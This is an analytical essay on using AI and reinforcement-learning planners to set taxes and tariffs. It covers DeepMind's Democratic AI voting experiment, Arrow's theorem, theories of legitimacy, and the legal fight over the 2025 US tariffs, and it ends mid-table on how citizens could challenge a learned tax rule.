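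Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the first idea in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Their planner shared out money in an investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, one "head" player received 10 coins, and the three "tail" players all received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. Players privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players.

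The researchers compared the planner's rule with three others:

- strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share;
- libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution;
- liberal egalitarian: each player is paid in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contributed.

Suppose the head player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the tail players have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

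| Rule | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. Under the libertarian rule, every player gains by contributing, but the initial inequality remains. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player little reason to contribute. If the tail players contribute everything, the head player ends the round with 10 coins by contributing nothing and 8.8 by contributing everything. Head players' contributions stayed flat under this rule, which left less to share.

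### How the simulated players voted

Training the planner on live votes would have taken too long and cost too much. Koster and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate how much people had contributed in earlier games. These virtual players then voted between two rules, A and B, according to a formula:

chance of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R is the player's total payout under a rule, divided by the number of coins they receive each round. The planner's reward was the sum of the four players' probabilities of voting for its rule. In training, it competed against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among blends of the three rules above. The planner trained on about 20 million simulated votes.

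A reward based on votes still contains value judgements. Paying one coin to a player who receives 2 coins a round raises that player's R by 0.5, but paying it to the head player raises R by only 0.1. The formula also gives the planner little reward for helping a player who is unlikely to vote for it. Raising R by 1 increases the chance of a vote from 50% to 80% for an undecided player, but only from about 1.5% to 6% for a player who is 3 behind.

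Koster and colleagues based the formula on payouts relative to endowments because these had best predicted people's votes in pilot games. The main experiments gave more mixed evidence. In regressions in their 2022 preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, relative payouts helped predict votes against every algorithmic rival, but the absolute number of coins was the more reliable predictor against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules.

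### How real people voted

The researchers recruited participants in Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing websites. Each group played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a final four rounds that also earned them money. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so participants had no reason to vote for a rule they didn't prefer.

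The preprint and the published article give the same shares for the planner's rule except against human referees:

| Rival | Preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian, all groups | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian, most unequal groups | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 57.2% | 57.2% |
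| Human referees | 63.3% | 62.4% |

The 54.5% appears to be slightly too high. Both versions give it as 951 of 1,744 votes, but the preprint's breakdown by endowment adds up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. The larger total also matches the reported number of participants.

The 47.4% combines groups whose tail players received 2 coins with groups whose tail players received 4. Koster and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rules in the combined groups. But where the tail players received 2 coins, the planner's rule won 43.5% of the vote.

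The virtual players gave the planner's rule between 51.0% and 51.9% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, but its actual share among real players ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. A government that relied on the simulated vote would have imposed the planner's rule on the most unequal groups, where most real players voted for the liberal egalitarian rule.

The human referees were 61 former players, who earned £2 for each vote they won. They had trained for up to an hour, on three full practice games and a shorter refresher. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But the result shows only that the planner beat briefly trained amateurs. An economist with access to the same data might have designed a more popular rule.

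### The rule the planner found

The planner's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but penalized free riders more harshly. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a quarter of their coins gets a quarter as much as one who contributes everything. The planner's rule paid such a player almost nothing, and paid substantial amounts only to players who contributed about half or more. The researchers designed the planner without memory of earlier rounds, which let them draw its whole rule as a two-dimensional chart.

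The researchers also trained a second planner on simulated players who learned to maximise their own return. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid mainly the three tail players, who held a majority of the four votes. But real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and the planner's rule lost overall to the one trained on imitations of real people.

Wealth was the head player's main protection in this game. When the tail players have 2 coins each, the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, and neglecting that player empties the fund. A minority with little to contribute could not cause the majority the same loss. None of the experiments put one poor player in a group with three rich ones.

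Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They think this is less of a danger in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the planner's objective, much as democracies do through law. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and a majority vote is a poor way to decide this.

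"Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI" rejects "AI government", in which a system makes policy without human intervention. It presents Democratic AI as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt.

### What a majority vote leaves out

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling this work democratic. They describe it as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning" and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy.

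In Joseph Schumpeter's account of democracy, voters choose between competing leaders, who then have to govern and make strategic decisions. Robert Dahl emphasised organised groups, which work out what their members want and press for it. Jürgen Habermas and other theorists of deliberative democracy hold that people should exchange arguments and may change their minds as a result. Chantal Mouffe sees conflict over power and identity as a lasting part of politics, and doubts that every such conflict can or should be resolved.

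The objection about leadership is the weakest one against Koster and colleagues, because they leave the final decision to elected politicians. But if a parliament has to approve the planner's rule, the result is democratic mainly because of the parliament, and the simulated vote is closer to an opinion poll.

The point about deliberation is stronger, because the virtual players' voting formula is fixed and no argument can change how they vote. The real players chose between two rules and could not propose others. They answered questions about the rules after voting, and the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would benefit them personally. Such votes mostly measure who gained, which is useful for a legislature to know. But in a real election, people sometimes support a tax that will cost them money because somebody has persuaded them that it is fair.

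Sætra and colleagues also criticise Zheng and colleagues' hope that open code would help democratise policymaking, calling this "a hollow form of democratization" unless it is connected to something like public deliberation. Open code helps outsiders find flaws, as it did with the tariffs in the climate simulator, but a citizen who finds a flaw in a published tax planner gains no power to have it corrected.

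Several members of Koster's team later accepted much of the criticism. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that training on human votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", which overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They add that researchers still decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. People who know their votes will train a planner might also vote strategically.

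The same review describes a version of the method in which researchers no longer have to choose the rival rules. It starts from a random rule and has people vote between two games played under it. Researchers train virtual players on the results, use those players to improve the rule, and repeat the process with new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by humans. The team has since applied the general approach to a shared resource that players can exhaust. Throughout, the researchers still designed the game and decided what people could vote on.

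### Voting on the formula

Social Environment Design, the second proposal, comes from *Position*, the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Here people vote on the planner's aim instead of its rules. Each round has four steps:

1. People report their values to a voting system.
2. The voting system uses the reports to select a social welfare function.
3. The planner chooses taxes or other rules to maximise that function.
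4. People work and trade under those rules for a time.

The next round begins with another vote, and the economy continues from where it stopped. Designers can also limit how far the planner may move from the initial policy.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their voting system need not use majority rule, which could help protect minorities. But the system can also count the planner's own preferences. At the extreme, the planner could pursue revenue regardless of what people reported. Zhang and colleagues allow the planner's preferences to count so that the framework also covers auctions, but in a tax system this would give the government a vote on the objective it is supposed to carry out.

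Their example is a game in which simulated agents pick apples. If the agents strip an area bare, its apples never grow back. The planner taxes the apples and shares out the revenue equally, with the aim of maximising:

η × total apples + (1 − η) × apples of the agent with the fewest

No agent casts a ballot in the vote that is supposed to set η. The code gives each agent a fixed, random level of selfishness between 0 and 1 and sets η to the average. This is a poor stand-in for a vote on values, because a selfish agent with few apples might well prefer the second term. The result is also nearly fixed in advance. With 100 agents, η would fall between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time and would be the same in every round.

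Averaging can also give voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three voters want η to be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If they report honestly, the average is 0.5. If the third voter reports 1 instead, the average rises to 0.6, closer to the 0.7 that voter wants. Using the median would remove this incentive, because it stays at 0.5 however much the third voter exaggerates. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of getting honest reports to later work. Their paper proposes a research agenda, so it reports no experimental results.

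### Arrow's theorem

A vote on the planner's aim needs some way to combine people's rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B;
- the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C;
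- no single voter dictates the result.

Majority voting between pairs of options meets all three conditions, but it can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on the objective for the two-worker economy. The sum leads to no tax, the product to a 20% tax, and the worst-off rule to a 40% tax.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
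| Group 2 | Product | Worst-off | Sum |
| Group 3 | Worst-off | Sum | Product |

Group 3 wants substantial redistribution or none at all, perhaps because it thinks a small tax isn't worth the cost of collecting. Two of the three groups prefer the sum to the product, two prefer the product to the worst-off rule, and two prefer the worst-off rule to the sum. This circular majority preference is called a Condorcet cycle.

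Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the tax. If people first vote between the sum and the product, the sum wins but then loses to the worst-off rule, so the tax is 40%. If they start with the product and the worst-off rule, the product wins but then loses to the sum, so there is no tax. If they start with the sum and the worst-off rule, the worst-off rule wins but then loses to the product, so the tax is 20%.

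Arrow's theorem doesn't mean cycles always occur. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. Without Group 3, the voters above would fit that pattern. Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their simulated tournament. But a choice that involves income, religious freedom and the environment may not fit on one line.

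The theorem doesn't apply to a system that collects numerical scores instead of rankings. But the system's designers then have to decide whether one voter's 7 means the same as another's. Voters can also exaggerate their scores, as in the averaging example.

The theorem applies to parliaments and elections as well, so it gives no reason to prefer a minister's judgement to a planner's. The main difference comes after the vote, when a parliament caught in a cycle can amend the options or bargain over other issues, and the losers can reopen the question once they see the results. A planner needs a single objective and pursues whichever one won, even if most voters preferred another.

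### Can people choose ends before means?

Zhang and colleagues take the idea of voting on values from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Hanson proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, while betting markets predict which policies would raise it. One market would estimate future welfare if a policy passed, and another if it failed. The policy would become law if the first estimate were clearly higher.

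Social Environment Design keeps the vote from Hanson's system but replaces the markets with a planner, which removes a useful check. Anyone who thinks a market forecast is wrong can bet against it and make money if they are right, whereas a planner relies on its simulator. Markets have their own problems, since people with more money can place larger bets. Both systems depend on people being able to state what they want before anyone works out how to achieve it.

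The political scientist Charles Lindblom questioned that assumption in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that people usually discover how much they value different aims by comparing specific policies. How much someone values more equality depends on how much equality they already have and what they would have to give up to get more. People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

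In the two-worker economy, a 20% tax reduces total well-being from 25 to 24 and raises the poorer worker's from 5 to 7.2. Increasing the tax to 40% reduces the total by another 3 and gives the poorer worker only 0.6 more. Many people would accept the first trade and reject the second. If they had been asked in advance to choose between "the greatest total" and "the good of the worst off", they might have picked either one, and either way the planner would have set a tax they didn't want.

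Ends and means are also harder to separate once voters can see what each aim would give them. The richer worker has a well-being of 20 if the sum wins and 13.2 if the worst-off rule wins. People who know this can vote for whichever aim produces the tax they prefer, and they are then voting on taxes rather than values. That isn't necessarily bad, but it undermines the claim that citizens settle the values and leave the details to the planner.

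Repeated voting answers part of Lindblom's objection, because people can change the aim after living with its effects, but they would still pay the unwanted tax in the meantime. Democratic AI comes closer to what Lindblom described, since its players compared two rules after experiencing both. But the players never stated an aim, so the public has no formula to debate. Officials could combine the two approaches by showing people the taxes that several objectives would produce and letting them revise the objectives before any tax took effect.

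### Who controls the objective?

The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the public should control the goals of AI systems in general. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, notes that such a system maximises one measurable objective while the people it affects have conflicting interests. Almost every choice it makes therefore creates winners and losers, and somebody has to decide how to weigh their interests. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, which summarises the 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, argues that in practice the people who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy choose the objective.

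That description fits Auto.gov well, since its designers chose a reward that served token holders. It fits public taxation less well, because an elected government already has some democratic control over its own systems. In a review of the book, Autor (2026) notes that Kasy does not fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general.

Kasy also explains why letting individuals withhold their data would not give them control. A system learns patterns from many people and applies them to everyone. If a tax planner learns from some nurses' data that nurses rarely cut their hours when taxes rise, it can raise taxes on nurses, including those who never shared any data. Kasy concludes that the people affected have to make such decisions together.

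Kasy thinks a national ballot every four years is not enough for this. One alternative is sortition, in which a randomly selected, representative group meets regularly to study, debate and decide an issue. Another is liquid democracy, which lets everyone vote on each important issue or delegate their vote. A randomly selected panel would answer several of the objections above, since its members could hear arguments, examine the taxes that each objective produces and change their minds. It would still need a voting rule when members disagreed, so Arrow's theorem would still apply.

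Kasy argues that ordinary people can debate the objectives of algorithms even if the algorithms are too complex for them to understand. Autor compares this to voting on who has right of way at a crossing, which doesn't require an engineering degree. According to a passage Autor quotes from the book, different algorithms for the same prediction problem "will all give roughly the same predictions". That is less true of simulated economies, where results can depend on the choice of language model, as in the Nepalese town, or on the accounting for relief payments, as in the pandemic model. A panel that controlled only the objective would have missed both problems.

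*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power a democratic process has over an AI system. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, the public process only informs the decision. At level 2, the public process makes a decision that takes effect unless the company or government amends or vetoes it, and at level 3 that decision is binding. At level 4, binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions. At level 5, the public also controls when and how these processes happen.

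On this scale, Koster and colleagues' method would reach level 1, because the votes inform the elected officials who make the decision. Social Environment Design would be close to level 4 if a body with lawful authority over taxes adopted it, because every round begins with a binding vote. It would not reach level 5 as long as its designers chose the voting system, the simulator and the list of welfare functions on the ballot.

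A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit everyone to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. With the voting system from the apple-picking example, a level 4 process would bind the planner to the average of a randomly assigned trait.

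## Does it matter who sets a tax or tariff, and by what procedure?

Suppose a parliament sets a 20% income tax after a year of debate. In a neighbouring country, a planner picks the same rate overnight and it takes effect automatically. People in both countries pay the same tax and get the same services, so a reward function based on outcomes gives both taxes the same score. Many people would still think that only the first state has a right to collect the money.

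Philosophers call that right legitimacy, and a decision can be legitimate without being good. People who think a tax is unwise often accept that parliament was entitled to pass it, and they pay it while campaigning for its repeal.

### Where legitimacy comes from

On one view, legitimacy depends on results, so a planner that reliably set better taxes than parliament would have the stronger claim to set them. But knowing what is best doesn't usually give anyone the right to impose it. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no right to impose the diet. People also disagree about which results are good, and a planner can't settle that disagreement because it can't start without a reward function that already ranks those results.

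Proceduralists hold that a decision binds even the people who dislike it if everyone had an equal part in making it. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process as one whose participants are equal in some way at an essential stage, and list protection from domination among the common justifications for democracy. Drawing a tax rate out of a hat would also treat everyone equally, so equality can't be enough. The philosopher David Estlund therefore requires a procedure to be fair and to make better decisions than chance would.

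John Rawls argued that people in power owe citizens reasons that those of different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept, such as that a lower tax on food helps poor families. A minister who adopts a planner's tax schedule can give such a reason for the planner's objective, but may struggle to give one for the rate in a particular bracket. Zheng and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for why their planner taxed income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily.

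All three views concern whether a government has the right to decide. Whether people believe it does is a separate, factual question. Weber, as Mökander and Schroeder explain, argued that modern states rest on the authority of predictable, impersonal rules. He was describing why people accept being ruled. A government can win that acceptance by censoring its critics, and many people can resent a tax passed by a fair vote.

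Automation can also be defended on procedural grounds. Mökander and Schroeder cite Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that automating the work of front-line officials makes people freer and more equal, and conclude that people should support it for the same reasons they support the rule of law. A benefits clerk with discretion has power over every claimant, while a program applies the same rule to everyone. This argument works well for applying a tax rule, but not for choosing one. When a planner chooses the rule, the person who writes the reward function and decides what the planner can adjust has the discretion, so taxpayers depend on that person's will instead of the clerk's.

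### Participation and explanation

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", threatens legitimacy even when the algorithms decide well. He held that people affected by public decisions must be able to understand and take part in the decision-making. When a system outperforms officials, people have a reason to defer to it even if nobody can follow its reasoning. Danaher was not confident that either resisting such systems or accommodating them would solve the problem.

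Few people understand the existing tax code, and most take part in setting it only by voting. A learned schedule with seven brackets is much easier to read. But a journalist can usually trace a provision of the code to the people who proposed it and the arguments they made, while tracing a learned rate would lead to a reward function, a simulator and a training run.

The philosopher Seth Lazar separates what power is for, how it is used and who uses it. A good aim doesn't make up for the wrong person pursuing it. Lazar argues that people who hold power must be able to explain its use to the whole political community, not just the people it directly affects, because the community has to judge whether they are acting properly and with authority. A nurse whose tax bill has risen may want to know which part of her income caused it, but the public also needs to know who chose the reward function,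 who could have rejected the result, and which law gave them the power. Research on interpreting neural networks doesn't provide that information.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who later co-wrote the criticism of DeepMind's voting experiment, published a qualified defence of AI technocracy in 2020. He imagined an AI system that could devise public policy better than people, and considered objections about participation, transparency, accountability and the fact that machines are not moral beings. He concluded that none of these objections defeats the idea, provided that people control society's fundamental goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup. He thought such a system might even improve participation.

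These conditions are hard to meet. People would have to decide on their goals separately from the taxes that serve them, which Lindblom thought they usually can't do. They would also have to be able to run the tax system without the planner. After the planner had set rates for ten years, a finance ministry might have nobody left who knew how to design a tax, and the option of switching the planner off would then be a much weaker safeguard.

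### Delegating a rule under US law

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that US agencies could use machine learning to make regulations within existing law. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that machine learning can meet this requirement because somebody must specify the objective mathematically before the algorithm can run. Officials would choose the objective and remain responsible for the rules. A planner could even have a clearer mandate than some agencies, whose statutes require them to act in the "public interest".

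An old tariff law supports their argument. It required the president to investigate what goods cost to produce at home and abroad, and to set tariffs that equalised the costs. If a pair of shoes cost $10 to make in the United States and $8 abroad, the tariff would be $2. The Supreme Court upheld this law in 1928. Congress had chosen an aim that was close to a formula, and the executive branch worked out the rates.

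The test is also easy to pass, and Justice Neil Gorsuch called it "relatively lax" in a 2026 opinion. An agency could pass it with an objective that few citizens would recognise as their own, so passing the test does not answer Danaher's or Lazar's arguments.

Coglianese and Lehr also assume that the officials who set the objective have the power to make the rule. A US tariff dispute that began in April 2025 showed what happens when officials lack that power.

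### A tariff from a published formula

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Officials calculated them with one short formula, without reinforcement learning. Like a reward function, the formula reduced the aim of trade policy to a single quantity, which anyone could look up.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade agency, published the method. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* sets out to find the tariff that would bring the trade deficit with each country to zero. Its assumptions lead to this formula:

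change in tariff = (exports − imports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Exports and imports are US trade with the given country. φ is the share of a tariff that is passed on to import prices, and USTR set it at 0.25. ε is the percentage by which imports change when their price rises by 1%. USTR defines ε as negative but gives its value as 4, so the calculation works only if ε is read as −4.

Suppose the United States imports $100 billion of goods from a country and exports $60 billion to it. The formula gives a tariff of 40%. USTR assumes that import prices rise by a quarter of the tariff rate, which here is 10%, and that each 1% rise in price cuts imports by 4%. Imports therefore fall by 40%, to $60 billion, and trade balances. The two constants, 0.25 and 4, multiply to 1, as Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports.

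The constants still matter, because other values would not cancel. USTR mentions recent evidence that ε is closer to 2 in the long run, which would double the tariff in the example to 80%. It supports its value for φ with evidence that tariffs on China had little effect on retail prices. But φ refers to import prices, and a shop can absorb a tariff that its supplier has paid in full. If import prices rose by the whole tariff, φ would be 1 and the formula would give 10% instead of 40%.

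The aim is just as open to dispute. USTR justifies the tariffs partly by the loss of 6.6 million manufacturing jobs, but the formula has no term for jobs or the prices shoppers pay. It scores a country only by its trade balance with the United States.

*Three Points on Trump's "Reciprocal" Tariffs*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the White House then halved each result. In the example, a 20% tariff would cut imports to $80 billion and leave half of the deficit that the formula was meant to eliminate. Canada and Mexico were exempt from this round, and Russia did not get the 36% rate that the formula implied. Trump also set a minimum of 10% and soon raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, then to 125% a day later. Even so, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) found that the tariffs in force in December 2025 closely tracked the 2024 US trade deficit with each country.

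Outsiders could check all of this within days because the formula was public and simple. A learned tariff rule would have been much harder to analyze. But publishing the calculation did not give the president the authority to use it.

### Why the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, including by tariff. Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

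In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law never mentions tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Three of the six added that a president needs especially clear permission from Congress for a power this large. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case.

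Roberts's opinion doesn't assess the formula. In a passage that two colleagues joined, he wrote that the justices "claim no special competence in matters of economics". The result would have been the same if φ had been correct, or if the tariffs had worked exactly as USTR predicted. The objection would not have applied if Congress had enacted the same rates.

By August 2026, customs officials had processed nearly $100 billion in tariff refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?* (2026). If the administration had trained a planner to set tariffs under IEEPA, importers could have made the same case against its tariffs, however well the planner performed in a simulator.

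### The same 10% under three laws

Trump imposed a new tariff on the day of the ruling. Its rate was 10%, the same as the old minimum, but it rested on a different law:

| Tariff | Legal basis | Main requirements | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: at least 10% on most countries | IEEPA | An emergency declaration | Supreme Court found no authority for it |
| February 2026: 10% on most imports | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | A serious international payments problem; at most 15% for 150 days | A trade court found it unlawful; most importers kept paying during the appeal |
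| July 2026: 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners | Section 301 of the same act | An investigation, consultation and published findings | The administration went on to plan further tariffs |

The trade court objected that the administration had read Section 122 too broadly, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trade Court Holds the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs to Be Unlawful*. Weaver, in *CIT Limits Injunction in Section 122 Tariff Case*, reports that the judges split 2–1 and that their order protected only the three plaintiffs. For a time, everyone else still had to pay the 10% tariff.

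The July figures come from Main Street Independent's *Trump administration plans second tariff step over industrial subsidies* (2026). That article also makes the common mistake of stating that the Supreme Court ruled the 2025 tariffs unconstitutional. The Court interpreted a statute, which Congress could amend to change the result.

A planner's designers could build in some of these legal requirements, such as Section 122's limits of 15% and 150 days, as simple restrictions on the tariffs it can set. Section 301 instead requires officials to investigate, consult the people affected and publish their findings. Li (2026) reports in *China's worker protections scrutinised as US weighs forced-labour tariffs* that, at a hearing before the July tariffs, business groups and labour advocates argued over whether the tariffs would improve workers' rights or just raise costs. A simulator could estimate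 both effects, but only if its designers had thought to include them.

### Did the procedure change anything?

A sceptic could say that the courts achieved very little, since importers were soon paying similar tariffs under another law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted this in his dissent, suggesting that other statutes might allow most or all of the same tariffs. The July hearing may not have mattered much either. A week later, Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that trade lawyers were confident the new tariffs would be ready before the old ones expired. If the outcome was already decided, the hearing was close to the token consultation that a planner would produce if it were rewarded for holding hearings.

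But the procedures did constrain the administration. It had to return money, accept a lower ceiling and a deadline, and give reasons that others could test. In November 2026 USTR issued formal findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, with a separate report on each (USTR, 2026). Under IEEPA, as the administration read it, the president could have changed any of these rates overnight. Importers gained partly from the results, which a reward function could in principle count, and partly from no longer being subject to one person's decision.

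Gorsuch's opinion in the same case gives several reasons for having a legislature set taxes. Debate draws on the knowledge of many representatives and "tempers impulse". Laws that need broad support tend to last, which lets people plan their lives. The process also gives each citizen a stake in the result. The first two reasons concern results that a good planner might also achieve, since it could draw on more data than any parliament and its designers could penalise frequent changes. The last depends on citizens' part in making the law, which a planner can't supply by setting better rates.

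Gorsuch's description of the legislature is flattering. Parliaments also pass taxes in a hurry or as favours to donors, and some citizens have far more influence than others. These failings weaken a parliament's claim to legitimacy, but they don't give that claim to a planner.

### What central banks have that a planner lacks

Democracies already let unelected experts make important economic decisions. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. The committee publishes its votes and minutes, and its members answer questions in parliament. The government can take over the decision in extreme circumstances.

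This division could be a model for a planner, with elected politicians setting the objective and the planner finding the best way to reach it. But the politicians would have to define the objective more precisely than the US Congress has for the Federal Reserve. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices without saying how to weigh one against the other, and the Federal Reserve itself chose the 2% inflation target in 2012. The weight on unemployment can decide which interest rate is best, as in the earlier example with three rates. Committee members can disagree about that weight, vote, and change their minds next month. A planner needs a number for it before training starts, and if the central bank's engineers supply that number, they settle a question that Congress left open.

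Legislators could set the weight themselves, which would arguably be more democratic than the present arrangement. But they would have to revise it when circumstances changed, and they leave it vague partly because nobody can foresee every crisis.

Delegating taxes is harder to justify than delegating interest rates. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should delegate to independent bodies only when they can state a clear goal and the public's preferences are fairly settled, and that such bodies should not make big choices about who gains and who loses. Interest rates also affect the distribution of wealth, but income tax exists largely to decide who pays. By Tucker's test, it is easier to justify letting a planner steady inflation than letting it choose whether to maximize total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off.

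In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested giving an independent body more responsibility for designing taxes. His complaint about the existing process was reasonable, since lobbying fills tax codes with exemptions that few voters would choose. But unlike a reinforcement learning system, the members of such a body would be identifiable people with terms of office and a duty to defend their proposals in public.

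### Taxes that already change by formula

Formulas also change taxes and benefits without a new vote each year. US income-tax brackets rise with inflation, so if prices rise by 4%, a bracket that started at $50,000 will start at $52,000. Without the adjustment, people whose pay had only kept up with prices would move into higher brackets. The formula preserves a decision that Congress made, and a taxpayer can check the result with a calculator.

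Even when a legislature sets a tax, a technical choice can move a lot of money. In 2017 Congress tied income tax brackets to a measure of inflation that usually rises more slowly than the old one. If the difference is a quarter of a percentage point a year, the brackets will start about 5% lower after 20 years than under the old measure, and more income will fall into the higher ones. Few voters noticed the change, but their representatives voted for it, so opponents know who was responsible.

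A legislature can override a formula that gives a result its designers didn't expect, as Britain's did with the state pension. Under the "triple lock", the pension rises each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. In 2021 measured earnings jumped by about 8%, largely because people were returning to full pay after the pandemic. Parliament passed a law to suspend the earnings part for a year, and pensions rose by 3.1% instead. A planner with a fixed reward could not have made that correction. Pensioners could also object that the government had broken a promise, and vote against it.

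In each of these arrangements, there are people who can explain a calculation, override it and lose their jobs over it. A legislature can give a planner a mandate by writing the planner's objective into law, and officials can hold hearings before they adopt its recommendations. It is harder to give reasons for a planner's decisions. A central banker can say which evidence changed a decision, while a planner's operators can often say only that the chosen rate scored highest. It is also harder to remove someone over a bad decision, since retraining the planner corrects the error without holding anyone responsible.

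If a government treats a learned tax schedule as a draft, a minister has to defend it in parliament, and voters can remove that minister. If new rates take effect automatically, the minister can blame the system, whose designers were never elected. A minister's signature adds very little legitimacy if the minister signs hundreds of changes a year without reading them.

### What do citizens think?

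In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment in which 572 participants judged European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the quality of the process and its results the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

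The finding of no difference is tentative. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 190 people, and an experiment of that size would often fail to detect a difference of less than 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence that people object to AI deciding alone is stronger than the evidence that they are indifferent to its help.

Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues found a similar pattern in British studies published in 2024. Respondents wanted AI to have less weight in public decisions than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to advise rather than decide. Koster and colleagues propose the same advisory role for their method.

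A differently worded question can give a very different impression. In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries by Spain's IE University, 51% of the Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Some of them may have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians. The proposal would have left most seats with people, so it was closer to shared control than to rule by AI.

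The 2020 and 2021 results came before ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed now that more than a billion people use AI. None of these studies asked people to live under a learned tax. Support for a real planner might depend on whose taxes went up, much as votes in DeepMind's investment game followed players' own interests.

Governments have a practical reason to care about these attitudes, because a tax is easier to collect from people who accept it. But popularity doesn't establish a right to rule. Even if polls had shown overwhelming support for the 2025 tariffs, the president would still have lacked the power to impose them under IEEPA, and the government would still have owed importers refunds.

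## How could the people affected challenge a learned rule?

Importers recovered their money from the 2025 tariffs without showing that the formula was wrong, because the president had no power to impose the tariffs. Someone who objects to a learned tax may not have that argument, because a legislature can properly authorise a planner that then sets a bad rate. Without it, they have to find out what went wrong and who can correct it.

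### A shopkeeper's six objections

Imagine a country where a planner proposes income tax rates each year and the finance minister brings them into force by regulation. A shopkeeper earns $60,000. This year the rate on income between $50,000 and $80,000 has jumped from 30% to 45%, so she owes $1,500 more. The fault could lie in six places:

| Target | Her objection | Who needs what information | Where to take it | Remedy |
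|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The figures on shops come from two boom years | An economist needs a description of the records behind the simulator | The statistics regulator | Better data and retraining |
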